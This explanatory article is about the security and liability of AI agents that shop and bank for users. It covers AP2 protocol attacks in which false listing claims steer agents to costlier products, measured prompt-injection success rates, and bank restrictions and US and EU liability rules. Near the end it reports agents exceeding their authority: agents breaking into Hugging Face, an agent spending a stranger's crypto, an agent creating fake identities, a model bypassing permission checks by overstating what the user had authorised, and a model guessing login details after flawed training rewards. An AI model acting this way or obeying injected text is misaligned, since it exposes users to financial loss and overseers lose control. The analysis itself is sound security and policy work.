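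These results are good for a user who knows the seller and the price, but they depend on the limits being set. AP2 comes with two sample shopping agents, and the one for purchases with the user present leaves the limits empty. A developer who copied that sample would get the signatures without the payee list or the spending limit. The user would still see the order before approving it, so a careful user might catch a wrong payee or price.

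Sellers can also steer an agent without giving it instructions. In another test, Louck and colleagues added a false claim to a listing, for example that the cheaper product had been discontinued and replaced by a more expensive one. This made the agent recommend the more expensive product in 73.3 per cent of cases with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 41.1 per cent with GPT-5.5 and 1.2 per cent with Claude Opus 5. Claude often checked with the shop or suggested another product instead of accepting the claim.

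Google's consumer assistant was vulnerable too. When the researchers pasted the false claim into the chat, the assistant ignored it in all eight trials. When it read the same claim on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 trials. The samples are small, but it never did so in 12 trials on a page without the claim, so the claim was almost certainly the cause.

Suppose a user sets a $100 limit for waterproof walking shoes and a suitable pair costs $62. A false claim leads the agent to buy a $98 pair from the same shop instead. The payee, amount and signatures are all correct, but the user pays $36 more than necessary. A $65 limit would have blocked the payment.

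One of the attacks happens before any spending limit applies, because a shopping agent asks the credential provider which cards are available before it has an order to sign for. With an older Flash-Lite model that AP2's samples used by default, text in a listing made the agent look up another user's payment methods in 90 per cent of 50 trials. This revealed card descriptions, such as the last four digits, but no money moved. Google accepted the report as a bug of moderate severity and was working on a fix when the paper came out.

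Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, examined AP2 more broadly. They listed 48 threats and rated 8 of them high in at least one type of system. They couldn't find a complete public AP2 system to test, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight high-rated threats. Systems built by real companies may have protections or flaws that the test system lacked.

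Their analysis shows a weakness in payee lists for online marketplaces. A user may approve a payment to the marketplace without knowing which seller will supply the goods, so a list that permits only the marketplace could still let the agent buy from a dishonest seller there. The user would also need to limit the sellers or rely on the marketplace to vet them.

Small losses are hard to notice. If a dishonest seller gets 10,000 agents to pay $2 too much, it makes $20,000, but no single user has much reason to complain. The marketplace, card network or payment processor can more easily spot the pattern because it sees many customers' payments.

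Louck and colleagues propose two more checks. The first compares the order with what the shop displayed, which catches extra items and changed prices. The second asks the user to confirm when the agent picks a product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. In their tests, the second check flagged all 68 orders in which a false claim had steered the agent to a more expensive product. It also asked for confirmation on all 16 legitimate orders for a more expensive product in which the user hadn't stated a budget.

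The second check skips the prompt when the user has stated a budget and the order is within it. This avoids unnecessary prompts, but the $98 shoes would go through under the $100 limit without the user's confirmation. When the price difference matters, the software could show the user the cheaper pair even if the more expensive one is within budget.

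## Why do banks shut out their customers' agents, and who pays for a mistake?

Even if a user caps what an agent can spend, the bank may block the agent. In one week of October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said they do not allow outside AI agents to move customers' money. They gave security and unclear liability as reasons. Banks could also lose billions of dollars a year if agents moved idle deposits into accounts that pay more interest. If an agent with access makes a mistake, the customer will probably bear the loss under US law, though a customer whose agent was hijacked has a better claim against the bank.

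### What the banks said

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced the bank's policy on AI agents on an October 13 earnings call. A spokesperson told Hong that the bank refuses agents it detects trying to log in with a customer's credentials. Bank of America explained its own limits on CNBC the next day, according to *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026). *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) also names Schwab among the firms that restrict agents.

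| Bank | What it restricts | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents that log in as a customer | Data sharing that the customer has authorised; its own tools, including one that sweeps spare cash |
| Bank of America | Agents' access to deposits, until it has settled who is liable | Rules on liability, which it is writing with agent developers |
| Citigroup | Outside agents that log in or carry out transactions | Read-only links through certain data companies |
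| Charles Schwab | Outside agents that move money; it blocks Meta's Muse dozens of times a week | Its own tool, Charley |

Bank of America says its restriction is temporary. The bank wants a person to approve any money leaving an account, but an agent could still prepare the payment. Citi's rule, as stated, has no end date.

A week later, the Axios report *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said Morgan Stanley had also begun blocking outside agents. A spokesperson for the bank said it hadn't observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Both accounts could be true, since a bank can block agents as a precaution.

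The sources also described agents that appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. In some cases agents contacted the banks' call centres. Reuters could not verify the report, and it calls for caution because the same sources say many banks can't tell whether an agent is doing what its user asked. A bank that can't see the instructions can't easily know that an agent exceeded them, unless the customer complains or shows it the conversation.

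### Why a bank can't tell who is acting

The agents in these reports generally got access to accounts through credential sharing, in which a customer gives an agent their own login. The bank checks the password, perhaps sends a code, and then treats every request in that session as the customer's, even if the agent made it.

Suppose an agent misreads an electricity bill and pays $842.00 instead of $84.20. The bank's records show that the customer signed in and paid $842.00 to a certain account, but not who entered the amount, what the customer had asked for or what the agent had read. The bank would need all of this to tell whether the payment was a mistake, a theft or something the customer had changed their mind about. In November, panelists at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated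 to an agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) describes how a bank can see what the agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

Banks don't publish how they detect agents, but websites have several common ways to spot automated visitors. An agent in a cloud browser connects from a data centre, while most customers connect through a home or mobile network. The agent may use a device the bank hasn't seen before, fill in a whole form instantly, or click the exact centre of every button.

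An agent that works in the customer's own browser is much harder to spot than a cloud agent, because it shares the customer's device, network address and cookies. Banks therefore probably catch more cloud agents than browser extensions, although an extension may have access to many more of the customer's accounts.

A detector can also lock out real customers. Suppose, for illustration, that a bank has 10 million logins a day, of which 10,000 are by agents. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the agents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the people will flag 9,000 agents and 99,900 people. About 92 per cent of the flagged logins would belong to people. Some of them may have been flagged only because they used a password manager or a screen reader. The same problem arises whenever agents are rare. A bank can reduce the harm by asking for another check instead of refusing the login.

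Banks accept read-only links because these identify the company collecting the data, can't move money, and can usually be cut off without changing the customer's password. Mills reports that most banks have authorised such access or are moving towards it, and that they already grant it to budgeting apps such as Quicken.

### Poppy: an agent that identifies itself

Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks restricted agents. It pointed instead to the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, a proposed standard it is developing with Sierra, which makes AI customer service agents. The companies announced it on October 6, a week before the banks' restrictions.

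According to Personal Agent Protocol, the standard's website, a company that takes part publishes a file telling agents how to connect. At a bank, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent reads the file and sends the customer to the bank's own sign-in page.
2. The customer signs in there, so the agent doesn't need the password, and chooses whether it may view the account, make changes or both.
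3. The bank gives the agent its own access, tied to that customer and those permissions.
4. If the agent then uses the bank's web pages, its browser proves which session it belongs to, and the bank applies the permissions on every page.
5. The access lasts until the customer or the bank revokes it.

The bank would then know that an agent was acting, for whom, and with what general permission. It could refuse the agent's transfers while still accepting the customer's own. In *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, Daly (2026) also sees digital identities for agents as a way to address many of the banks' problems.

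Poppy's permissions are still too broad for payments. As of October, the draft let customers choose only read-only or write access, according to poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker. At a bank, write access might cover correcting a postcode and sending $10,000, unless the bank set narrower limits. Version 1.0 came out in November, but *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a Korean guide to the standard, reports that signed approvals and payments tied to an approval were still on the roadmap. A bank that wants a person to approve each payment would need similar features or its own approval screen.

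Adoption of Poppy is growing faster than compatibility. According to the same guide, all Shopify stores publish a Poppy file automatically, and Muse looks for one on every site it visits. But on November 17 the files at three Shopify stores and at Mercury, which offers business bank accounts, still used version 0.4, which an agent built only for version 1.0 can't use. Banks may also have to choose between standards, because two of Poppy's backers, Stripe and Shopify, already take part in a rival protocol run by Visa (Dina, 2026, *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*).

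Poppy also lets a company accept the customer's email and password from the agent. A bank that allowed this would know it was dealing with an agent, but the agent would again hold the customer's login.

An agent that has been properly identified can still make mistakes or follow a hidden instruction, and its credentials will still look valid afterwards. Neely (2026) argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that a protocol can determine who gets access but not who is liable for an agent's error.

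### Security, or $47 billion in deposits?

The banks' security argument is strongest for shared logins, because a bank has to consider the risk across many customers at once, which a customer deciding whether to trust an agent has no reason to do. If a flaw in a popular agent let criminals take $500 from each of 100,000 accounts, the losses could reach $50 million before anyone noticed the pattern.

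Dimon's phrase "rogue agents" covers several different dangers, though. Hong mentions a cybercrime campaign in which three agents working for criminals allegedly helped to breach at least 27 organisations and take more than 600,000 card records. Blocking a customer's chosen assistant does not stop criminals' agents, although better detection might help with both kinds of agent.

Bank of America also worries that an agent might split a customer's savings among several new accounts, and that the customer might later have trouble tracing the money. Albu reports that the bank is working with agent providers to prevent this. Keeping a record of each transfer seems a more direct remedy than a ban, but the sending bank can't produce the whole record if the agent moves the money again elsewhere.

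Critics can also point to a commercial motive. Many people leave money in checking accounts that pay almost nothing, and banks use these cheap deposits to fund loans. An agent could move spare cash every day to accounts that pay more. Someone with $10,000 earns $10 a year at the US average of 0.1 per cent, but would earn $330 to $500 at the 3.3 to 5 per cent available elsewhere.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, estimated that paying 3 per cent on all of these deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. The economist also warned that widespread use of such agents could affect the wider financial system, because banks would lose a cheap source of money to lend.

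The $47 billion is best read as an upper limit at that interest rate. The deposit total probably includes a lot of business money that consumers' assistants don't control, and households need to keep some cash for bills. If agents moved a tenth of the deposits, or forced the banks to pay 3 per cent on that tenth, it would cost the banks about $4.7 billion.

Albu reports that US lenders have themselves told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products. JPMorgan's plan for its own cash sweep also suggests that it objects more to outsiders moving the money than to software doing so. But a bank that cared only about keeping customers ignorant of better rates would block read-only links too, since an agent can use one to spot idle cash and recommend another account. The restrictions mean that customers must move the money themselves, which many will never do.

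Both motives are probably real. A bank's policy on shared logins makes sense on security grounds alone. Once agents can identify themselves and ask for approval of each payment, a bank that still refuses them will have a much weaker security argument, so its motives will be easier to judge.

### The case against a ban

A customer who dislikes a bank's website, or can't use it easily, may reasonably want to use other software. A blind customer could get more help from a good agent than from a screen reader on a badly designed page. The money belongs to the customer, and banks already deal with people who act for someone else under a power of attorney. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* expresses hope that the banks will stop short of a full ban.

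Blocking can also make agents harder to supervise. If a bank refuses every agent that identifies itself, developers and customers have a reason to disguise their agents. A customer might switch from a cloud agent that the bank can detect to an extension that it can't, or have the agent phone the call centre. Poppy's creators argue that the current contest between detection and evasion wastes effort on both sides and can't last.

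Competition also suffers if only the bank's own assistant can move money, because the bank has little reason to let it recommend a rival's savings account. PYMNTS found that 37 per cent of AI "power users" already use AI as their main tool for managing their finances, so the choice of assistant may affect where many people keep their money.

An AI agent differs from a person with a power of attorney, who can be sued for misusing it, usually handles one family's affairs and is unlikely to obey hidden text in an email. But these differences are stronger reasons for caps and for approvals like Scalable Capital's than for a complete ban. Several bank executives told Mills that they would need to find some middle ground.

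US law gives customers a stronger claim to share their data than to have an agent make payments. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires banks to give consumers their account information on request, and the Act's definition of a consumer includes an agent or representative acting for an individual. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, issued a rule that would have required banks to share this data with companies the customer authorised. The bureau began reconsidering the rule in August 2025, including who counts as a representative, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked the bureau from enforcing it that October.

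While the rule can't be enforced, customers depend largely on the links that banks choose to offer. The rule wouldn't have settled the dispute even if it were fully in force, because it required banks to share information, including details that help set up a payment, but didn't require them to let an outside agent operate the transfer form.

### When is a transfer unauthorised in the United States?

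In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, which implements it, protect consumers against unauthorised transfers. Regulation E defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it.

If a transfer meets the definition, the customer usually loses little: at most $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of learning about it, and up to $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it can lose all the money taken after those 60 days.

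The definition has an exception that matters a great deal for agents. It excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that this person is no longer authorised. The consumer is fully liable for those transfers, even when the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, as a family member or co-worker does in the official commentary's example.

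This exception doesn't clearly cover an AI agent, because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A bank could argue that the agent is the customer's tool, so the customer started the transfer. It could also argue that the customer gave the login to the AI company, which is an organisation. Under either argument, the customer would pay for the agent's ordinary mistakes.

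Suppose a hidden instruction makes an agent send $3,000 to a criminal. The customer could argue that the transfer was unauthorised because the criminal had no authority, the customer got no benefit, and the customer never gave the criminal a login. The commentary also treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone obtained the means of access through fraud or robbery. The bank would reply that the criminal never obtained the login, and that the customer had willingly given it to the agent that made the transfer. The customer loses at most $50 if they win and reported the theft promptly, but the full $3,000 if the bank wins.

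The customer's one advantage in this dispute is that the Act requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorised, and the bank's records don't show what the customer asked for. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect such questions to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation.

**An agent that misread its task.** An agent that pays the electricity company $842.00 instead of $84.20 had permission to pay that company, so it resembles the co-worker who exceeds the customer's permission. The customer is probably liable to the bank for the whole sum, but can ask the company to refund or credit the extra $757.80. If the agent misread the account number and paid a stranger, the customer has to hope that the stranger's bank can recover the money. Regulation E makes banks correct their own errors, but here the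 bank made the payment as requested.

**An agent that overspent.** OpenAI's Operator bought eggs for Geoffrey Fowler without asking him, and he received them. If it had paid from a bank account, that benefit would probably have kept the purchase from counting as an unauthorized transfer, even without the exception for shared logins.

Regulation E covers personal accounts, not business ones, and generally excludes wire transfers and payments made mainly to buy or sell securities. A Schwab customer whose agent bought the wrong shares would have to rely on other law.

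### Can a bank's terms shift the loss?

By late November, several banks had addressed the issue in their terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) names Citi, PNC and Citizens as banks that hold customers liable for what agents do with their accounts. Press accounts differ on how far the terms go. *AI Banking Liability* (The Korea Daily, 2026) describes customers as fully liable for agents' incorrect transfers, while *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports a warning that they could be held responsible.

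Such terms may change little when an agent makes an ordinary mistake, because the customer is probably already liable under Regulation E's exception. They matter more when an agent is hijacked. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act voids any agreement in which a consumer waives the rights it grants, and under the commentary to Regulation E, a bank can't increase a customer's liability because the customer was careless. If a court found that a hijacked agent's payment was unauthorised, the bank couldn't use its terms to make the customer pay more than the legal limit, but a customer who had read "you are liable" might never file a claim.

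PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported on December 7 that regulators were examining banks' liability policies. A day later, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers.

Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal banking agencies spent the year leaving AI agents out of their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to take the opposite approach. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the October restrictions and that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise an agent and who is liable when it goes wrong.

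A customer who stops trusting an agent should disconnect it and tell the bank. Under Regulation E, the customer's responsibility for a person who holds their login ends when the bank receives that notice. Changing the password and closing open sessions would also stop the agent from making more payments.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European law comes closer to settling who pays first. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) lets licensed companies start payments from a customer's bank account with the customer's consent. The bank can't refuse just because it has no contract with the company, although it can block access when it has evidence of fraud. If an unauthorised payment goes through such a company, the bank refunds the customer, then recovers the money from the company if it was at fault. The company must hold insurance or a similar guarantee. The UK has kept similar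 rules.

An AI developer doesn't get these rights just by having its agent log in as a customer. It would probably need a licence, or a partner that has one. Still, the arrangement settles what Bank of America is trying to settle by negotiation.

PSD2 also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments, which means customers must prove their identity in two different ways, such as with a password and a phone. Each approval must be valid only for the exact amount and payee, so an approval for $84.20 to the electricity company can't be reused to send $3,000 to a criminal. This works well if the customer reads the details on a phone that the agent can't control, but badly if the agent can read the codes or press the approval button.

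The bank must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, though in some cases it can deduct up to €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK. But customers must protect their login details, and they bear the whole loss if they fail to do so through gross negligence. A bank could argue that giving an agent both the password and the phone codes is grossly negligent. The bank's record that someone used the right codes isn't necessarily enough to prove gross negligence.

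| | United States | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | Disputed: the loss could be $50 or the whole sum | Refund likely, unless the customer approved the payment or was grossly negligent |
| Misread amount or account number | Probably the customer's loss | Probably the customer's loss if they approved it; the bank must try to help recover money sent to a wrong account number |
| Agent overspent | Probably the customer's loss | Depends on whether the customer or the agent approved the final amount |

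These are interpretations of general rules, and courts may apply them differently to agents. The UK also requires banks to reimburse up to £85,000 to many customers whom criminals trick into sending a payment. But those rules were written for cases where the criminal deceives a person, and it isn't clear that deceiving the person's agent would count.

### What the AI companies accept

AI companies put most of the risk on users as well. Anthropic holds users responsible for Claude's purchases, and both OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms limited what the company would owe. OpenAI's limit was the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's was the same, except that it counted only the previous six months of payments.

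For someone on a $20 monthly plan, that comes to at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. If a hijacked agent sent $3,000 to a criminal and the bank refused a refund, even a successful claim against OpenAI would leave the user $2,760 short. Consumer law in some places, including the EU and the UK, can override such limits.

This division of losses gives customers the strongest reason to prevent them, though customers can do little more than choose an agent and read its prompts. The developer can train the model and restrict its tools, and the bank can hold a suspicious payment. A developer that had to cover part of each loss would have more reason to build in spending caps and keep good records. It would also charge for the risk, so careful users would help pay for other people's losses, as they already do with card fraud.

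## If models become hard to trick, are the blocks still needed?

If hidden instructions almost never fooled an agent, keeping it off banking sites would prevent very little harm and deny its user a lot of help. Anthropic's figures partly support this argument. In August 2025 the company reported that 11.2 per cent of test attacks on its browser agent succeeded, and it now reports less than 0.08 per cent. But these figures come from different tests, and attackers can improve too. An agent can also misuse a bank account without being tricked. Better models therefore weaken the case for blocking whole sites much more than the case for capping what an agent can spend.

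### The argument for opening the sites

Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios in its 2025 pilot of Claude in Chrome. Claude worked in autonomous mode, asking the user for fewer confirmations. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2 per cent with them. In one attack without the safeguards, an email told Claude to delete messages for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking. The safeguards stopped that attack. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, they cut the success rate from 35.7 per cent to zero.

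An agent that fell for one attack in nine was unfit to use a bank account. Later models did much better. Anthropic's current safety guidance gives an attack success rate of less than 0.08 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 with the company's safeguards switched on. Opus 5 followed in July 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet".

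Blocks probably prevent more useful work as models improve, because an agent that can match a year of bank statements to a company's invoices in a few minutes is more useful than one that gets lost in the bank's menus. People also fall for fraudulent emails, and nobody proposes keeping them off their own bank's website. If an agent became harder to fool than its user, making the user pay the bill by hand could be riskier. Anthropic's move from blocking financial sites to asking first fits this reasoning, though the company hasn't explained the change.

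### What the tests measured

Anthropic changed the test as well as the model between the 11.2 and 0.08 per cent results, so the fall doesn't show that Claude became 140 times as hard to trick. The older figure comes from 123 cases in 2025, and the newer one from "internal testing that combines known effective attack techniques".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, has more detailed results, including some from Gray Swan, a security company that tests several developers' models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) has results for OpenAI from October.

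| Test | Model | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Share of 1,100 attempts | 2.64% without safeguards, 0% with them |
| Gray Swan's desktop test | Claude Fable 5.1 | Share of 2,800 attempts | 0.07% with or without safeguards |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Claude Fable 5.1 | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | 9.2% |
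| OpenAI's test of indirect attacks | GPT-6 Sol | Share of attacks | 2.87% |

Anthropic and OpenAI both updated their models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026; *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026), so these rates are for the previous versions.

Only the two results from Gray Swan's benchmark allow a fair comparison between companies. The benchmark used 1,804 attacks from public competitions in 37 scenarios, and some try to trigger unintended payments. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among the models from companies other than Anthropic, most of which had rates between 24 and 53 per cent. The comparison is still imperfect because Claude ran without its special protections against injection, while the other models may have had theirs.

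OpenAI's 2.87 per cent can't be compared with any of Anthropic's figures, because OpenAI uses its own scenarios and its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. OpenAI reports a much better result for direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's rules. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99 per cent of those. For a user with a bank account, the 2.87 per cent matters more, because it covers indirect attacks, in which instructions are hidden in emails and web pages. In August, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 3.77 per cent of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The article notes that these percentages aren't the probability of a real breach.

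Results from the same benchmark can also mislead when they come from different months. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8 per cent. Comparing July's figure for Opus 5 with September's 1.0 per cent for Fable 5.1 would suggest that the newer model had halved the rate, but on the same attacks the rate fell by almost four-fifths.

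A different model from the one in the table handled some of the attacks. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks related to hacking, Anthropic's software may pass it to the older Opus 4.8. This happened in 11 per cent of attempts in the browser test, or about 120, and 20 of the 29 successful attacks worked against Opus 4.8. Roughly one in six attempts against Opus 4.8 therefore succeeded, compared with its published rate of less than 0.08 per cent. These attempts were an unusual group, and Anthropic had switched the safeguards off, but the gap shows how much a rate depends on test conditions.

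Attacks like those in the browser test might also succeed sometimes, even though none did in the test. Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If attacks could succeed in 2.7 per cent of such scenarios, a test of 110 would still find no successful attacks about 5 per cent of the time (0.973¹¹⁰).

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests Google's newer models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark in which any attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded. The company has an interest in finding such failures, but its claim also implies that Carbon withstood every other benchmark it knew of.

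### Attackers who change their methods

In a fixed test, researchers replay a list of known attacks, while in an adaptive test, the attacker keeps changing the attack based on how the model responds. Fixed tests are easier to run and repeat, but a developer can train a model to resist every attack on the list without making it much safer against new ones. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the company makes its test attacks as strong as possible because it learns little from weak ones.

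Google DeepMind found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) that simple defences greatly reduced the success of basic attacks but did worse against adaptive ones, as SecurityBrief reported. Training helped more. SecurityWeek reports that one adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6 per cent of the time against the newer Gemini 2.5, though both models are now old.

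Repeated attempts also help an attacker. VentureBeat reports February 2026 figures from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 on a desktop. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had reached 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. If each attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance of success, the rate would reach 86 per cent after only ten attempts. Some scenarios evidently resisted repeated attacks, so extrapolating from the single-attempt rate overstates how much persistence helps.

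The most striking recent result comes from coding tests. Gray Swan has an automated attacker that learns from earlier attempts, and it ran this attacker 200 times in each of 40 scenarios. It then trained a stronger version for longer, on more varied attacks, and Anthropic published the results of both:

| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection safeguards |
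|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 faced the same 40 scenarios both times, and its failure rate rose from about one attempt in 37 to nine in ten. A developer who had loosened its permissions because of the earlier figure would have badly underestimated what a better attacker could do. Fable 5.1 itself held up well, since every successful attack on it worked against the older model that Anthropic's software had switched to. But users can't control the switch, so they are still exposed to those attacks.

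Anthropic considers this test deliberately harsh. The attacker trained on the same scenarios that Gray Swan used to measure it, while a real attacker doesn't know the details of the target and risks detection with every attempt. Both points are fair, but the one about real attackers is weaker for a consumer product, because a criminal can subscribe to the same agent, practise on a private account and use only the attack that worked.

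The results also apply to coding, and attack success rates differ greatly between kinds of work. In Gray Swan's desktop test, the attacker also adapted to the scenarios, yet only two of its 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. The browser test is less demanding in one respect, because Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and reused them on later models. The zero result shows that the current safeguards stop those attacks, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would hold up against an attacker who has studied them.

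### Two million tasks

Attacks that rarely succeed can still harm people when many use an agent. Suppose agents carry out two million tasks and one in 10,000 contains an attack, making 200 attacks in total. At the 2025 pilot's rate of 11.2 per cent, about 22 would succeed. At 0.08 per cent, an average of 0.16 would succeed, or about one for every 12.5 million tasks.

The number of tasks and the frequency of attacks are only illustrative, and the frequency wouldn't stay the same if developers opened financial sites to agents, because attackers go where they can reach money. Attacks would have to become 140 times as common, or about one in every 71 tasks, to cancel out the improvement from 11.2 to 0.08 per cent. That is a large increase, but hiding text in an email costs a criminal almost nothing.

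The amount within reach matters as well, as in the expected-loss formula. If each successful attack takes everything the agent can reach, the 200 attacks would cost:

| Attack success rate | $20,000 within reach | $100 within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | $448,000 | $2,240 |
| 0.08% | $3,200 | $16 |

An easily fooled agent with a $100 limit loses less than a robust agent with access to the full account. A developer does far better with both a robust model and a limit than with only one of them.

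These averages are for 200 unrelated attacks, but a sensible criminal would reuse one that worked. Anthropic warns that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarises it. Copies of the same model tend to share weaknesses more than people do, so an agent may be harder to fool than its user on average and still expose users to much larger losses in a single day. If a criminal found an attack that always worked and used it 200 times, the total loss would be $4 million with $20,000 within each agent's reach, or $20,000 with a $100 limit on each agent.

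### When nobody is attacking

Injection tests measure whether an attacker can make an agent do something, not whether the agent will exceed its authority when there is no attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR later investigated the incident. An OpenAI model also spent tokens from a stranger's crypto wallet. An agent that never obeyed a hostile web page could still do things like these.

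Rates of unauthorised action vary widely between models and tests. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol "went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time", compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. But independent testers saw Astra create fake identities and attempt simulated attacks on people who maintain public software. Even with the confirmation policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of OpenAI's workplace tests. OpenAI later added a warning to its report on Astra that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

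Anthropic looked for such behaviour in its staff's use of what was then its newest model. It found rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, the model started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic says all of this occurred in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the responses it monitored, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task.

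Even this small rate could outweigh the risk from injection. If each of the two million tasks took 20 responses, a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean at most 4,000 cases, compared with 0.16 successful attacks. Most of those cases wouldn't involve money, but if one in a thousand did, there would be up to four, or 25 times the number of successful attacks.

Anthropic also found that some of its training exercises for computer use had accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login details, and the model then began guessing them in other exercises too. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training runs, but that doesn't undo their effect on the model it had already trained. This makes it less safe for an ordinary user to rely on a separate browser profile with no bank login, which protects the account only if the agent stops at the login page. Banks usually limit wrong guesses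 and ask for a code, but blocking the bank's site would keep the agent from trying at all.

Resistance to injection and respect for the user's limits don't necessarily improve together. Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. But in Anthropic's behavioural tests, the same underlying model was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, and it more readily accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. It did ignore explicit restrictions less often than earlier models. A developer who relaxed permissions based on the injection score alone would have missed these mixed results.

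### Should permissions follow test results?

Someone who favours looser rules can accept all of this and still argue that permissions should follow measured reliability. A lender raises a customer's credit limit after a good record, and a developer could do the same for an agent. Rearranging the expected-loss formula gives the limit:

**amount within reach = acceptable loss ÷ (attacks met × chance each succeeds)**

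Suppose a developer accepts an expected loss of $5 per user per year, and each agent meets one attack a year. If attacks succeed 0.08 per cent of the time, the agent could have access to $6,250. The limit would fall to $185 at a success rate of 2.7 per cent, which a perfect score in 110 scenarios can't confidently rule out. It would be $39 at 12.8 per cent, the rate for Fable 5.1 against the stronger coding attacker with safeguards on. The method is reasonable, but the limit depends almost entirely on which test the developer believes.

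The best reply is that developers could rely on actual losses instead of laboratory tests, starting with small limits and raising them gradually as they see what goes wrong. This would work well for honest mistakes and common frauds, which produce frequent small losses to learn from. But it would give little warning of a new attack that works on every copy of a model at once, because the record would look excellent until somebody used the attack.

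Supporters of enforced limits argue that they still work when the model fails, whether because of an attacker, a misread number or the agent's own bad judgement. They can also point out that Anthropic achieved zero successful attacks in the browser only with extra safeguards around the model. That result is a poor argument for removing protection, although those safeguards also rely on trained classifiers that can make mistakes.

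Enforced limits have two weaknesses, though. The software can fail, as the broken permission checks at Anthropic show, and an agent may then carry on instead of stopping. People are also tempted to switch off strict limits, as many Claude Code users do with permission prompts, and a block that users disable protects them less than a looser rule they leave on.

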